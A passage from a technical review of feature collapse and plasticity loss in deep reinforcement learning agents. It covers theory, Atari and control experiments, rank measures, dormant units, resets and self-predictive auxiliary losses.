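The eigenvectors of P show how much faster. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers over the states that keeps its shape when each number is replaced by the average over the next states. Only its size changes, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. In the features, a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to exp(−t(1 − γλ)). The pattern with the same number in every state has λ = 1, because averaging equal numbers changes nothing. With γ = 0.99, the share of this pattern left at t = 10 is

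exp(−10 × (1 − 0.99)) = exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

For a pattern with λ = 0.5, which takes different values in different states, it is

exp(−10 × (1 − 0.495)) = exp(−5.05) ≈ 0.006

The part that all states share keeps about 90 per cent of its size, while the part that differs between states keeps about 0.6 per cent.

Take an environment with two states, A and B, in which the policy stays put with probability 0.75 and switches with probability 0.25. Its eigenvalues are exactly 1 and 0.5. A feature that starts at 3 in A and 1 in B develops like this:

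| Time t | Feature in A | Feature in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.584 | 1.377 | 1.207 |
| 10 | 1.816 | 1.803 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.000 |

By t = 10, the feature is still large, but it hardly distinguishes A from B.

Larger environments also have patterns with eigenvalues close to 1, which last longer. If a narrow door joins two rooms, a pattern that is positive in one room and negative in the other might have an eigenvalue of 0.99. That pattern keeps 82 per cent of its size at t = 10 and 14 per cent at t = 100. The features therefore stop distinguishing neighbouring positions within a room long before they stop distinguishing the two rooms.

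States merge in this way because temporal-difference targets use the estimate for the next state. If the heads trained on full returns instead, and every return were zero, all patterns would shrink at the same rate, exp(−t). The features would still shrink to zero, but the differences between states would stay the same relative to the features' size.

In the model, features also lose information when there are rewards. They approach Vεᵀ, where V is the policy's value function and ε is a random vector. Every feature is then a multiple of V, so two states with equal values get identical features, even if they require different actions. Lyle and Rowland also analysed a version with a weight variance of 1 and a learning rate of 1/M, in which the effect of the reward averages out as M grows and the features shrink to zero whatever the rewards are. The damage in the model comes from many fixed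 heads sharing the same target, and it is worst when that target is zero.

### One head can freeze the features instead

With a single trained head, the network can also predict zero by shrinking the output weights w. The features change at a rate proportional to w, so they then stop changing.

The smallest possible example has one state that always leads back to itself, one feature φ and one weight w. With no reward and equal learning rates of 1, the equations become

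dφ/dt = −(1 − γ)φw² and dw/dt = −(1 − γ)φ²w

Multiplying the rate of change of the feature φ by φ gives the same result as multiplying the rate of change of the weight w by w, so φ² − w² stays constant during training. Two networks can therefore both end up predicting zero while only one loses its feature. If φ starts at 3 and w at 1, the difference is 8, so the weight falls to zero and the feature stops at √8, or about 2.83. If φ starts at 1 and w at 3, the feature falls to zero and the weight stops at √8.

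Lyle and Rowland simulated the equations without reward in a gridworld of 105 cells divided into four rooms. They gave each cell 10 features and used 1, 20 or 200 heads. With one head, the features hardly changed. With many fixed heads, the features settled into patterns that vary little between neighbouring cells, as the theory predicts. When the researchers also trained the heads, as a real network does, the features eventually took on the pattern with the most negative eigenvalue, which varies sharply between neighbouring cells. The theory's prediction that neighbouring states become alike therefore depends on fixed heads.

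Real networks differ from the model in other ways too. The model stores each state's features separately, but updating a neural network on one screen also changes its features for others. The model trains on all states equally and in infinitely small steps, while a real agent trains on samples of the states it has visited, in steps of finite size. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the theory matches the behaviour of an Atari agent.

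Rectified linear units, which many networks use, could make collapse worse. These units output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes a small feature's input below zero for every screen, its unit always outputs zero and has no gradient to bring it back. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) compares two networks that both output zero for every input. In one, the output weights are zero but some hidden units are active, so a first reward can change the output weights. In the other, the hidden units are also zero for every input, so all its gradients are zero and no reward can change it. It is impossible to tell from the value estimates alone which network can still learn.

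### Predicting random rewards

If the features vanish because every head has the same target of zero, giving the heads other targets should prevent this. Lyle and Rowland used an auxiliary task from *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020), in which each extra head predicts the value of its own randomly generated reward, called a cumulant. A network with fixed random weights generates the cumulants, which are much less sparse than the game's rewards.

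In the model with many fixed heads, the features now approach

(I − γP)⁻¹Z

where Z is a table of random numbers. Multiplying a list of rewards by (I − γP)⁻¹ turns it into a list of values, so each feature becomes the value function of a random reward. Since these rewards differ from one feature to the next, the features don't all become multiples of a single pattern, as they do when every head predicts the game's own reward.

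This limit is not zero, but it still mainly reflects what the states have in common. In the two-state example, a random reward of 3 in A and 1 in B gives values of about 202 in A and 198 in B. The average value of 200 is a hundred times the average reward of 2, while the difference between the states only doubles, from 2 to about 4.

The version for Atari games avoids most of this imbalance. Its cumulant is 100 times the change in the random network's output f from one screen to the next. For a fixed policy, the value of this cumulant in the current screen x₀ is 100 times

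(1 − γ)(f(x₁) + γf(x₂) + γ²f(x₃) + …) − f(x₀)

which is a weighted average of future outputs minus the current one. Anything that stays the same on all screens cancels out. The head has to predict how the coming screens will differ from the present one, which it can't do if all screens have the same features.

Features can differ between states without being useful, so Lyle and Rowland also tested how well such features could represent the values of later policies. They improved a policy step by step on a chain of 30 states, with a reward of 2 at one end and 1 at the other. At each step, they calculated the four main patterns that random cumulants would produce. These patterns generally fitted the value functions of later policies better than four random features did, but the fit worsened as the policies grew further apart. Features learned without the task's reward can therefore be somewhat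 useful once the policy starts to improve.

The Atari tests used Double DQN, a version of DQN that overestimates values less. Lyle and Rowland compared random cumulants with two methods whose many heads all predict the game's own value, and with QR-DQN, which predicts the spread of possible returns. The games were Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q*bert and a sparse version of Pong, in which the agent gets a point for scoring but no penalty when the opponent scores.

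Random cumulants generally did well in the two games with sparse rewards, especially Montezuma's Revenge. To the researchers' surprise, they also helped in games with frequent rewards, though learning was unstable in Seaquest. The comparison with plain Double DQN is not entirely fair, because the agents with extra heads used a different optimiser and a tuned learning rate. The advantage over the other many-headed agents is more convincing, because the researchers tuned those similarly.

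Lyle and Rowland made sparse versions of Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q*bert by hiding the small, common rewards, such as those for eating ordinary pellets. None of the agents they tried learned to play these versions reasonably well. An auxiliary task that keeps features apart doesn't replace the information the hidden rewards provided about how to play.

### Two measures of the ability to learn

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) measured how training changes a network's plasticity, its ability to fit new targets quickly from its current weights. A reinforcement learner needs plasticity because its targets keep changing. Discovering a reward changes the values of the states that lead to it, and improving the policy also changes state values.

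Their direct measure is target-fitting capacity. Start with the network's current weights θ₀, choose a new target function f, and train for a fixed number of steps to reach weights θ′. The capacity is the average error that remains:

C = E_f E_x[(g(x; θ′) − f(x))²]

Here g is the network's output and x is an input. Despite the name, a higher number means the network is less able to learn. The target functions must not depend on the network. A network that can only output zero fits the values of a game without rewards perfectly, but it can't fit them once a reward appears.

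Lyle and colleagues first tried this outside reinforcement learning, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to reproduce the outputs of a target network with random weights, then replaced the target with a new one and continued training from the learned weights. They repeated this for 30 targets. Small networks fitted the later targets less and less well, but networks with around a million weights improved from one target to the next, so changing targets does not always reduce plasticity.

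In another test, all labels started at 0, and then more and more digits received the label 1. This resembles the situation of a learner that finds rewards after a long period without any. Small networks again had larger errors on later targets, though part of the increase may simply be because separating two groups of digits is harder than predicting 0 for every image.

They then took copies of DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow at different stages of training on Atari games and trained each copy to fit random targets. Copies from later in training were modestly worse at this in most games, including some with frequent rewards.

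The other measure, feature rank, is cheaper to calculate. Collect the features of n sampled states in a matrix Φ, with one row per state, and count

the singular values of Φ/√n that are greater than ε

The singular values measure how strongly the features extend in each independent direction. Lyle and colleagues set the threshold ε at 0.01. A high rank means the network can separate many states by changing only its final layer.

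In the two-state environment, the rank falls as the features decay. Each state starts with two features, one that is 1 in both states and one that is 1 in A and −1 in B. Both singular values are then 1, so the rank is 2. By t = 10, they have fallen to 0.90 and 0.006, and the rank is 1. Shortly after t = 460, the larger one also drops below 0.01, and the rank is 0. An earlier measure of rank, which compared each singular value with the largest one, would have stayed at 1 and so would not have shown the final disappearance of the features.

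### Collapse in Montezuma's Revenge

Lyle and colleagues measured the feature rank of Double DQN, QR-DQN and Double DQN with random cumulants over 200 million frames, with three runs for each agent and game. The rank was higher in Pong, where players often win or lose points, than in Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN with random cumulants kept a higher rank in Montezuma's Revenge and also scored more.

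The most dramatic collapse was that of QR-DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. QR-DQN has a separate output for each of many quantiles, the points that divide the distribution of possible returns into equal shares. If no reward ever arrives, every quantile is zero, so all of these outputs have the same target of zero. This is the closest match between the theory and a real agent. Lyle also proved a version of the result for QR-DQN's own loss, again with a very large number of outputs.

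The evidence from other agents is less clear. In the detailed comparison of a few games, the rank fell consistently only where rewards were sparse. But when Lyle and colleagues measured Rainbow on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, its rank fell after the first 10 million frames in most of them. Evidently, rank can fall without sparse rewards, though sparse rewards may make the loss more severe.

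Among the games in which Rainbow scored below human level, nearly all those with a low feature rank had less than half the average human score, while those with a high rank tended to have higher scores. Lyle and colleagues concluded that a high enough rank seems to be necessary for learning, but not sufficient. The correlation alone can't establish this, because an agent that plays better also reaches more varied screens and collects more varied rewards, both of which can raise the rank.

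In one run on sparse Pong, the agent happened not to score during its initial period of random play, and its features collapsed. Its feature rank rose sharply only after several million frames, and it learned the game shortly afterwards. This order fits the view that the agent had to recover its features before it could improve. But a lucky point could have started both changes, by giving the encoder something to distinguish and the policy something to repeat. The run shows that an agent can recover from collapse without help, though recovery may take millions of frames.

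### Holding on to the initial outputs

To test whether collapse causes poor performance, Lyle and colleagues needed to prevent collapse without giving the agent new information about the game. Random cumulants wouldn't work, because the heads that predict them learn how screens follow one another. They therefore devised Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), which trains the network to keep reproducing some of its initial outputs.

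InFeR adds k extra heads g₁ to gₖ to the features and stores a copy of the network's initial weights θ₀. During training, it adds the following loss, averaged over screens x from the agent's stored experience:

L = E_x[Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − βgᵢ(x; θ₀))²]

The main experiments used 10 heads, β = 100 and a weight of 0.1 for this loss. β is large because an untrained network tends to produce very small outputs. If a head outputs 0.02 for a screen before training, its target for that screen is 2. A network with vanished features would output 0, for a squared error of 4. If the features were large but identical for all screens, each head would output the same value for every screen and still be wrong about most of them.

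On the sequence of digit-labelling tasks, a network trained without InFeR ended up no better than guessing, and InFeR prevented almost all of this decline. In Atari games, InFeR raised the feature rank on average, but not in every game.

InFeR raised Rainbow's overall score on the 57 games. The gains came mainly in games where Rainbow alone was far below human level, with one of the most striking in Montezuma's Revenge. InFeR improved Double DQN only slightly on average, and the only significant gains were in games with sparse rewards. Rainbow made no consistent progress in Tennis, Solaris or Private Eye with or without InFeR, and Lyle and colleagues did not think this kind of collapse was the reason.

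InFeR also slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids and James Bond. The network has to reproduce its old outputs with the same features it uses to learn the game's values, which leaves less capacity for learning those values. To test this explanation, the researchers doubled the width of the last hidden layer for both Rainbow and Rainbow with InFeR. In the games where InFeR had slowed learning, its disadvantage shrank, disappeared or, in some games, became an advantage.

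Another control tested whether the heads help simply by preserving a few random features for the final layer to use. The researchers attached the output of a frozen random network to Rainbow's features, without InFeR. This agent did no better than ordinary Rainbow, so the benefit must come from InFeR's effect on how the earlier layers learn. However, the control was narrow. According to Lyle, it added one random feature and compared the agent with one that had a single InFeR head, whereas the main results used ten heads.

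### Better features or better exploration

Lyle and colleagues concluded from Montezuma's Revenge that an agent protected from collapse can make progress on sparse rewards "without the help of good exploration strategies". Their best evidence comes from Double DQN, which explores with epsilon-greedy. It scored zero throughout training without InFeR, but with InFeR it overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million of 200 million frames, even though Rainbow explores in a more elaborate way, by adding noise to the network's weights.

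The result is plausible because an agent playing at random occasionally finds the first key, and a network whose features still differ between screens may learn from these successes.

But two agents with the same exploration rule may not explore equally well. If every screen has the same features, the action with the highest estimated value is also the same on every screen, so the agent repeats it apart from an occasional random move. If the features differ, the preferred action can change from screen to screen, which may take the agent to more places even before the first reward. InFeR could therefore have improved exploration indirectly. Because each agent learned from games it had played itself, the experiment cannot separate this effect from better use of the same rewards. Training both networks on the same recorded games would have separated the two. Lyle describes exploration and representation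 as two levers that affect each other, a more cautious reading that fits the evidence better.

Lyle and colleagues plotted InFeR's improvement on Montezuma's Revenge without stating a score. They compared InFeR with Double DQN and Rainbow, but not with an exploration bonus. C51 with DeepMDP's auxiliary losses, which also act on the features and give no bonus for novelty, scored below 800 points on this game, while one run with pseudo-counts reached 6,600 in half as many frames as the InFeR agents had. These agents differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but nothing in the results suggests that better features can replace an exploration bonus here. Better features seem to help an agent learn more from the few rewards it finds.

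Later work supports the general idea of keeping a network close to its starting point, though not InFeR itself. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO with several remedies, some of which did worse than no remedy. The methods that consistently reduced plasticity loss, including in Montezuma's Revenge, were "regenerative" ones, such as a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their initial values. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that general-purpose regularisation, such as rescaling the activity within each layer, tends to work better than methods designed to preserve plasticity. It recommends trying the general methods first, whether or not the rewards are sparse.

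## Whether missing reward is the cause: rank loss in agents with frequent rewards, 2021 to 2026

Features also deteriorate in agents that receive plenty of reward. Rainbow's feature rank fell in most of the 57 Atari games on which Lyle and colleagues measured it, and most of those games give points often. Many researchers therefore suspect that features deteriorate because the learning problem keeps changing. The states the agent visits and its temporal-difference targets both shift during training, and the network has to fit each new set of targets starting from weights shaped by the previous set.

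Blaming missing reward for an agent's failure to learn involves three claims, any of which could be true without the others: features collapse only when rewards are sparse, sparse rewards are enough to make them collapse, and collapse is what stops the agent from learning.

### Collapse with plenty of reward

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN on recordings of Atari games without letting it play (offline reinforcement learning). They measured rank as the smallest number of singular values that add up to 99 per cent of the total. After an initial period of learning, the rank dropped steeply, often to between 20 and 100 for features with 512 dimensions, and scores generally fell with it. Using four times as much data did not prevent the drop. They called this implicit under-parameterisation,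 because a large network comes to behave like a small one while keeping all its weights.

The agents learned from recordings, so the rewards in their data stayed the same however badly they would have played. The games included Asterix, which gives points often, so a growing shortage of reward cannot explain the fall in rank there.

PPO agents also lose rank. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, testing each robot with two types of network unit. The policy network's rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups. The score collapsed in three of the games and for three of the four robots. Only one of the games, Gravitar, was chosen for its sparse rewards.

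In the games, the inputs to the units of the last hidden layer grew steadily larger, and more and more units died, meaning they output zero on every screen. In the worst runs, the policy ended up giving the same, nearly uniform action probabilities everywhere, which could be mistaken for exploration if judged only by its randomness. This happened in Phoenix, a shooting game with frequent rewards, so collapse does not require sparse rewards. The separate value network still had high rank when the policy collapsed.

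### Changing targets and self-made targets

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided each unit's average absolute output by the average for its layer, and called the unit dormant if the result was at or below a threshold. If a layer's four units have average absolute outputs of 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the layer's average is 1, and the last unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.1. In DQN, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training.

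To find out why units go dormant, Sokar and colleagues first trained an image classifier, which involves no reward. The number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. They then trained DQN on recorded games, and dormancy still rose even though the data no longer changed. It fell when they replaced the temporal-difference targets with fixed random ones. They concluded that the main cause is changing targets, not changing data.

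Kumar and colleagues instead attributed rank collapse to bootstrapping, the practice of training a network on targets computed from its own earlier estimates. In a gridworld, the rank collapsed even when they gave the network new random weights before each new set of targets, so that no damage could build up from one set to the next. It did not collapse when they trained the network on the observed returns of a fixed policy.

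Training on observed returns or fixed random targets removes both changing targets and bootstrapping, in which the network trains on its own output, so those experiments cannot show which one causes the damage. The other experiments separate them. Rank fell in a network that inherited no weights, and dormancy rose in a classifier that did no bootstrapping. Bootstrapping may therefore explain the loss of rank, while changing targets may explain the dormancy.

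Kumar and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why bootstrapping reduces rank. Gradient descent tends to favour solutions that use few independent features. This is often harmless or even useful when the labels are fixed, but in bootstrapping the simplified network computes the next targets, so the simplification compounds. Rewards can counteract this by adding information to the targets that the previous network did not contain.

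In the simplest case, every reward is zero and every state leads back to itself. Leaving aside the discount, the network trains on a copy of its own output, and nothing opposes the loss of rank. But in a simplified model, the same happens with frequent rewards once the targets are almost equal to the previous estimates, so a reward that the network already predicts protects the features no better than a missing one.

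*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical explanation for slow learning late in training. It considers a learner that keeps every episode and has fully fitted its network to all of them. When the learner adds episode k, only that episode produces new errors, and it makes up 1/k of the data. The initial gradient is therefore proportional to 1/k, and the thousandth episode has a hundredth of the influence of the tenth. This holds whether rewards are sparse or frequent.

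The derivation leaves out the effect of changing targets. It also assumes that the learner never discards old episodes. With a fixed-size memory, the share would stop shrinking. Still, when Wu and colleagues sampled recent experience more often, several agents, including Double DQN and SAC, learned better.

Units can also die because of the images. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) counted the live units among the 64 in the layer after the encoder, in agents whose encoder keeps its random initial weights. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that hardly changes, so the encoder's outputs for different screens are close together and far from zero. As a result, a randomly initialised unit is usually either on for every screen or dead, meaning off for every screen.

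Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, which moves the screens as a group towards zero. The number of live units rose from 3–6 to 59–63, with the same game, rewards and encoders. Earlier that year, *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) had used the number of live units as a measure of a game's complexity. The later experiment undermines that reading. It also gives reason not to attribute dead units to sparse rewards merely because one game has more of them than another.

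### What sparse rewards add

Sparse rewards can still make collapse more likely. In Gravitar, the rank of PPO's value network collapsed before the policy network's did. In most other environments, Moalla and colleagues found that the value network's rank dropped markedly only after the score had fallen and rewards had become rarer. This order suggests that missing reward damages value networks in particular, but it is only a correlation.

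In another experiment, the policy and the value estimates shared every layer except the output layers. Sharing reduced the risk of collapse in Phoenix and another game with frequent rewards, but in Gravitar the shared features and the score both collapsed completely. A value network damaged by sparse rewards can evidently damage a policy that depends on the same features.

Gravitar and Phoenix differ in many ways besides their rewards, so Moalla and colleagues then hid each reward in Phoenix with a probability of 90 per cent. Sharing layers had helped with the full rewards, but it hurt when most were hidden. This is much better evidence than a comparison between games, because the screens and rules stayed the same.

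However, the mask changed the average size and noise of the rewards as well as how often they arrived. A reward of 1 that survives with probability 0.1 has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The values the network had to learn were therefore ten times smaller for the same policy, and the rewards were much noisier relative to their average size. Dividing every reward by ten without hiding any would show how much of the effect comes from size alone. The experiment also tested whether sharing layers helps or hurts, which is a narrower question than whether sparse rewards make features collapse.

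Sparse rewards alone do not make every network collapse. The worst runs on other games left more than 510 of the 512 units dead, but no run on Gravitar did when the policy had its own network. InFeR, which trains a network to reproduce some of its initial outputs, raised the rank in many games without changing their rewards.

The design of the network can matter more than the game. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, trained DQN on recordings of Asterix and Gravitar and changed one part of the set-up at a time. They used the same measure of rank as Kumar and colleagues:

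| Change | Effect on final rank |
|---|---|
| Tanh units instead of rectified linear units | +67 ± 7 |
| Learning rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.0003 | −54 ± 8 |
| Gravitar instead of Asterix | −9 ± 8 |
| Extra loss that compares altered copies of a screen | +8 ± 8 |
| 5 per cent of the recordings instead of all | +5 ± 8 |

Switching from a game with frequent rewards to one with sparse rewards changed the rank about a seventh as much as switching between rectified linear units and tanh units. Tanh units have outputs between −1 and 1 and do not get stuck at zero as rectified linear units do. Comparing the two games reveals little about exploration, though, because the agent learned from recordings and never had to find the rewards itself.

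### What a low rank means

Researchers define rank in several ways, which can give different results for the same features. For example, a feature matrix might have singular values of 10, 1 and 0.05 after division by √n. The feature rank counts the values above 0.01, so it is 3. Kumar and colleagues count how many of the largest values are needed to reach 99 per cent of the total. Their measure gives 2, because 10 and 1 together make up 99.5 per cent. Moalla and colleagues' main measure squares the values first and gives 1, because 10² alone is just over 99 per cent of the sum. Shrinking all the features in equal proportion can lower the feature rank but not the other two measures.

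In practice, the measures of rank usually move together. Moalla and colleagues tracked five of them during training and found average correlations between 0.51 and 0.99. A more serious doubt is whether low rank harms the agent at all.

In a narrow range of settings, Gulcehre and colleagues found, as Kumar and colleagues had, that agents with a higher rank scored better. When they included more models and a wider range of learning rates and other settings, the link between rank and score disappeared and in some cases almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features scored as well as the best agents from the narrow range, and some agents with a high rank played badly.

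The timing of the rank collapse also matters. In many runs, the rank fell to a single digit within a few updates without harming performance, then rose again as the agent learned more complex behaviour. It collapsed a second time in only some runs, often together with the score. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the early drop happens because the network first learns simple behaviour, which needs only a few features. By the same reasoning, a low rank is not yet a handicap for an agent that hasn't found a reward.

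The link between rank and score was strongest in networks with rectified linear units. In Gravitar, those with above-median rank scored 1.15 units higher on a normalised scale than those with below-median rank, while the gap in Asterix was only 0.09. With tanh units, the gaps were 0.19 and 0.01. Rank may therefore matter more when rewards are sparse, as in Gravitar, but the evidence is weak. Gulcehre and colleagues call these gaps treatment effects, but they could not set the rank directly. They sorted finished runs by rank, so whatever lowered a run's rank could also have lowered its score.

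### Repairing the features

A better test is to raise the rank of the features and see whether learning improves. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty of σ²max − σ²min to the loss, where σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest singular values of the features. The penalty pushes the singular values closer together, and it generally raised the rank. With small sets of recorded play as training data, it improved DQN in all 16 games tested, with a median gain of 74.5 per cent. It improved CQL, a method designed for recorded data, in 11 games, with a median gain of 14.1 per cent.

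When the agents learned from their own play, the penalty raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6 per cent but lowered DQN's by 11.5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the penalty addresses a symptom rather than the root cause.

Dormant units seem to do harm by limiting what the network can learn next. When Sokar and colleagues removed units as they became dormant, the agent's performance did not change, so it had not been using them. They then trained a network with many dormant units to imitate a better agent. Its performance got worse, while a network with fresh random weights kept improving. The two networks also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not show that the dormant units caused the difference.

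Their method ReDo comes closer to doing so. At regular intervals, it gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. If a unit was completely inactive, this lets it learn again without changing the network's output. Across 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the drop in performance that DQN suffered when it made more updates per move. Performance collapsed when randomly chosen units or the most active ones were reset instead, so the benefit came from resetting dormant units specifically.

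In PPO, collapsed features also disable a safeguard. PPO stops increasing an action's probability in a state once it has grown by a set proportion, such as 10 per cent, in one round of updates. This works only if training on one state has little effect on the others. Suppose only one unit is still active, with an output of 1 in state x and 3 in state y, and the policy starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of two actions. If the same action did well in both states, its probability reaches the limit of 0.55 in y first. Training on x continues until the probability there also reaches 0.55, but by then the shared weights have raised the probability in y to about 0.65, 29 per cent above its starting value.

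Moalla and colleagues therefore added a penalty on how far the inputs to the last hidden layer move during each round of updates. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, this raised the rank, kept more units active and prevented the collapses in score. These results are good evidence that controlling the features helps, but the penalty also limits how much the policy changes, which might have helped even if the features had not degraded.

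Repairing the features does not always improve play. In Norton's Pong experiments, subtracting the average screen let agents reach a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, which none had managed in 50 million steps on the original screens. In Breakout, the same change kept more units alive but did not clearly raise scores. Other Pong agents learned to play at expert level with only 3 to 8 live units, although they needed much longer, so having few live units can slow learning without preventing it.

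The case that collapse causes failure is strongest when every unit in the policy's last hidden layer is dead and the network can't tell screens apart or recover. Mild rank loss is a much less reliable sign of trouble.

Experiments with resets suggest that the damage often lies in the weights. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) trained PPO to make a simulated ant run while the friction of the ground changed every 20 million steps. With ordinary training, dormant units accumulated as returns fell. In other runs, they regularly moved all units part of the way back towards random initial weights, moving the least useful units the most. Returns suffered a lasting drop of at least 4,000 points in more than 40 per cent of runs with ordinary training, and in none of the 15 runs with partial resets.

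Resets can help even when the task never changes. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) compared ordinary SAC with a version that periodically erases its networks but keeps its stored experience. On four simulated control tasks, erasing the networks raised average performance over training by about 9 per cent with one update per step, and by 38 per cent with four. Both versions had the same rewards, so the trained weights must have been limiting performance. A full reset removes dead units, large weights and low rank at once, so it cannot show which of them was responsible. Maheshwari and colleagues regard the precise cause of plasticity loss as still unknown, since researchers have found counterexamples to every warning sign proposed so far.

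## Training the encoder on signals other than reward, 2022 to 2026

Resets and penalties help a network stay able to learn, but they don't provide a training signal. While rewards are missing, an encoder needs other information about how states differ. It can get this by learning to predict actions (inverse dynamics) or artificial rewards (random cumulants). It can also learn from the order in which states follow one another, which the agent observes even if it never receives a reward.

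### Predicting the next features

In self-predictive learning, a network called the predictor takes the features of the current state and the action, and predicts the features of the next state. The encoder φ and the predictor P both train on the squared error:

L = ‖P(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

This is DeepMDP's transition loss with the error squared, so it is again zero when the encoder outputs the same vector for every state. Temporal-difference learning also trains an estimate towards a later estimate, but the reward ties its estimates to the environment. Self-prediction lacks this tie, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, yet systems that use it often work well.

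*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) describes one such system, which adds the loss to Rainbow and computes the target φ(s′) with a second encoder. The second encoder's weights are a moving average of the first encoder's, and no gradient changes them, which is called stopping the gradient. Training can then improve the prediction, but it cannot reduce the loss by moving the target towards it.

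The two-state environment in which the policy stays put with probability 0.75 and switches with probability 0.25 shows why this helps. Suppose the encoder has a single feature, which is 3 in state A and 1 in state B. The average next feature is 2.5 after A and 1.5 after B. Let the predictor multiply the current feature by a number p. The value of p with the smallest squared error is

p = (3 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.5)/(3² + 1²) = 0.9

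The predictions are 2.7 and 0.9, so the errors are +0.2 and −0.6. If each error is multiplied by its feature, the sum is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 = 0. This sum is always zero when p is optimal, since otherwise a slightly different p would predict better. Training changes each feature in proportion to its error, so the feature in A falls while the feature in B rises three times as fast. If the steps are tiny, the sum of the squared features stays at 10, so the features cannot all shrink to zero. If the gradient also flowed through the target, training would shrink the features, because halving them all would quarter the loss.

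Tang and colleagues proved the general result that ΦᵀΦ stays constant during training, where Φ is the table of features with one row per state. Features that start out independent therefore remain independent. In the example, the single feature keeps its size but ends up at √5, or about 2.24, in both states, so it no longer distinguishes A from B. Two independent features cannot both end up with the same value in every state, because they would then be multiples of each other. So the theorem rules out total collapse for an encoder with at least two independent features, but it does not guarantee that any particular pair of states remains distinguishable.

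The proof assumes a predictor that is optimal at every moment, infinitely small training steps, a fixed policy and no loss that depends on reward. In simulations of 100 random environments, two features that began at right angles stayed nearly at right angles when training closely met these conditions. They began to align when the researchers let the gradient through the target or added noise to the predictor. Larger training steps also caused partial collapse. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to predictors that use the action, to encoders that use past observations and to moving-average targets. This version still assumes a linear encoder, a linear predictor and no reward loss, so neither theorem covers a deep network that is also learning to act.

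Tang and colleagues also worked out which differences between states tend to remain in the representation. If a move from one state to another is always as likely as the reverse move, training favours the patterns whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. These are the patterns that the current state predicts best, such as the difference between two rooms joined by a narrow door. But training can get stuck before it reaches them.

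### Rank when rewards are sparse

Ni and colleagues tested self-prediction on simulated robots, using a 50-feature encoder that started at full rank. When the gradient flowed through the target, both rank and returns fell, and rank fell further for robots with larger observations. Stopping the gradient at the target prevented much of the decline.

The sparse-reward test used 20 MiniGrid tasks, small gridworlds in which the agent sees only a patch of 7 by 7 cells and gets a reward only for completing the task. The baseline was R2D2, a Q-learning agent with a memory, and the rank of its representation fell during training. With self-prediction and a moving-average target, the agent kept its rank and earned clearly higher returns. But when the target came from an exact copy of the current encoder, the rank fell even though the gradient was stopped. The theorem treats both kinds of target alike,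 so it cannot fully explain these results.

The researchers also trained the encoder on self-prediction and reward prediction, without the value loss. This did much worse than training the encoder on both self-prediction and the value loss.

Predicting the next observation worked even better in MiniGrid, where observations are small and contain no distractions. An encoder that discards all information can't predict observations well, because the target doesn't depend on the encoder. But when the researchers added up to 256 random numbers to the robots' observations, the agents that predicted observations deteriorated much faster than those that predicted features. Ni and colleagues recommend predicting observations when rewards are sparse and predicting features when observations are noisy, but this advice doesn't cover tasks with both problems.

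### Controlling how features spread

Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues (2024), in *iQRL*, trained an encoder on self-prediction alone but quantised its features, restricting them to a fixed set of values. In experiments, the features kept their rank, and iQRL outperformed other recent representation-learning methods on continuous-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Quantising probably helps because the encoder can no longer reduce the loss by gradually shrinking the features. But an encoder that gave every state the same quantised code would still have zero loss, so the evidence that the method prevents collapse is experimental.

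Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, used a penalty that a constant encoder cannot satisfy. At each training step, the method does the following:

1. Take the feature vectors of a batch of states.
2. Draw a few random directions and project every vector onto each of them, which gives one number per state and direction.
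3. For each direction, penalise the difference between the distribution of these numbers and a bell curve with mean zero and a fixed variance.

If all states have the same features, every projection of those features is a single point instead of a bell curve. If the features fill only a few dimensions, their projections onto some directions have almost no spread. The penalty in each case does not depend on the reward.

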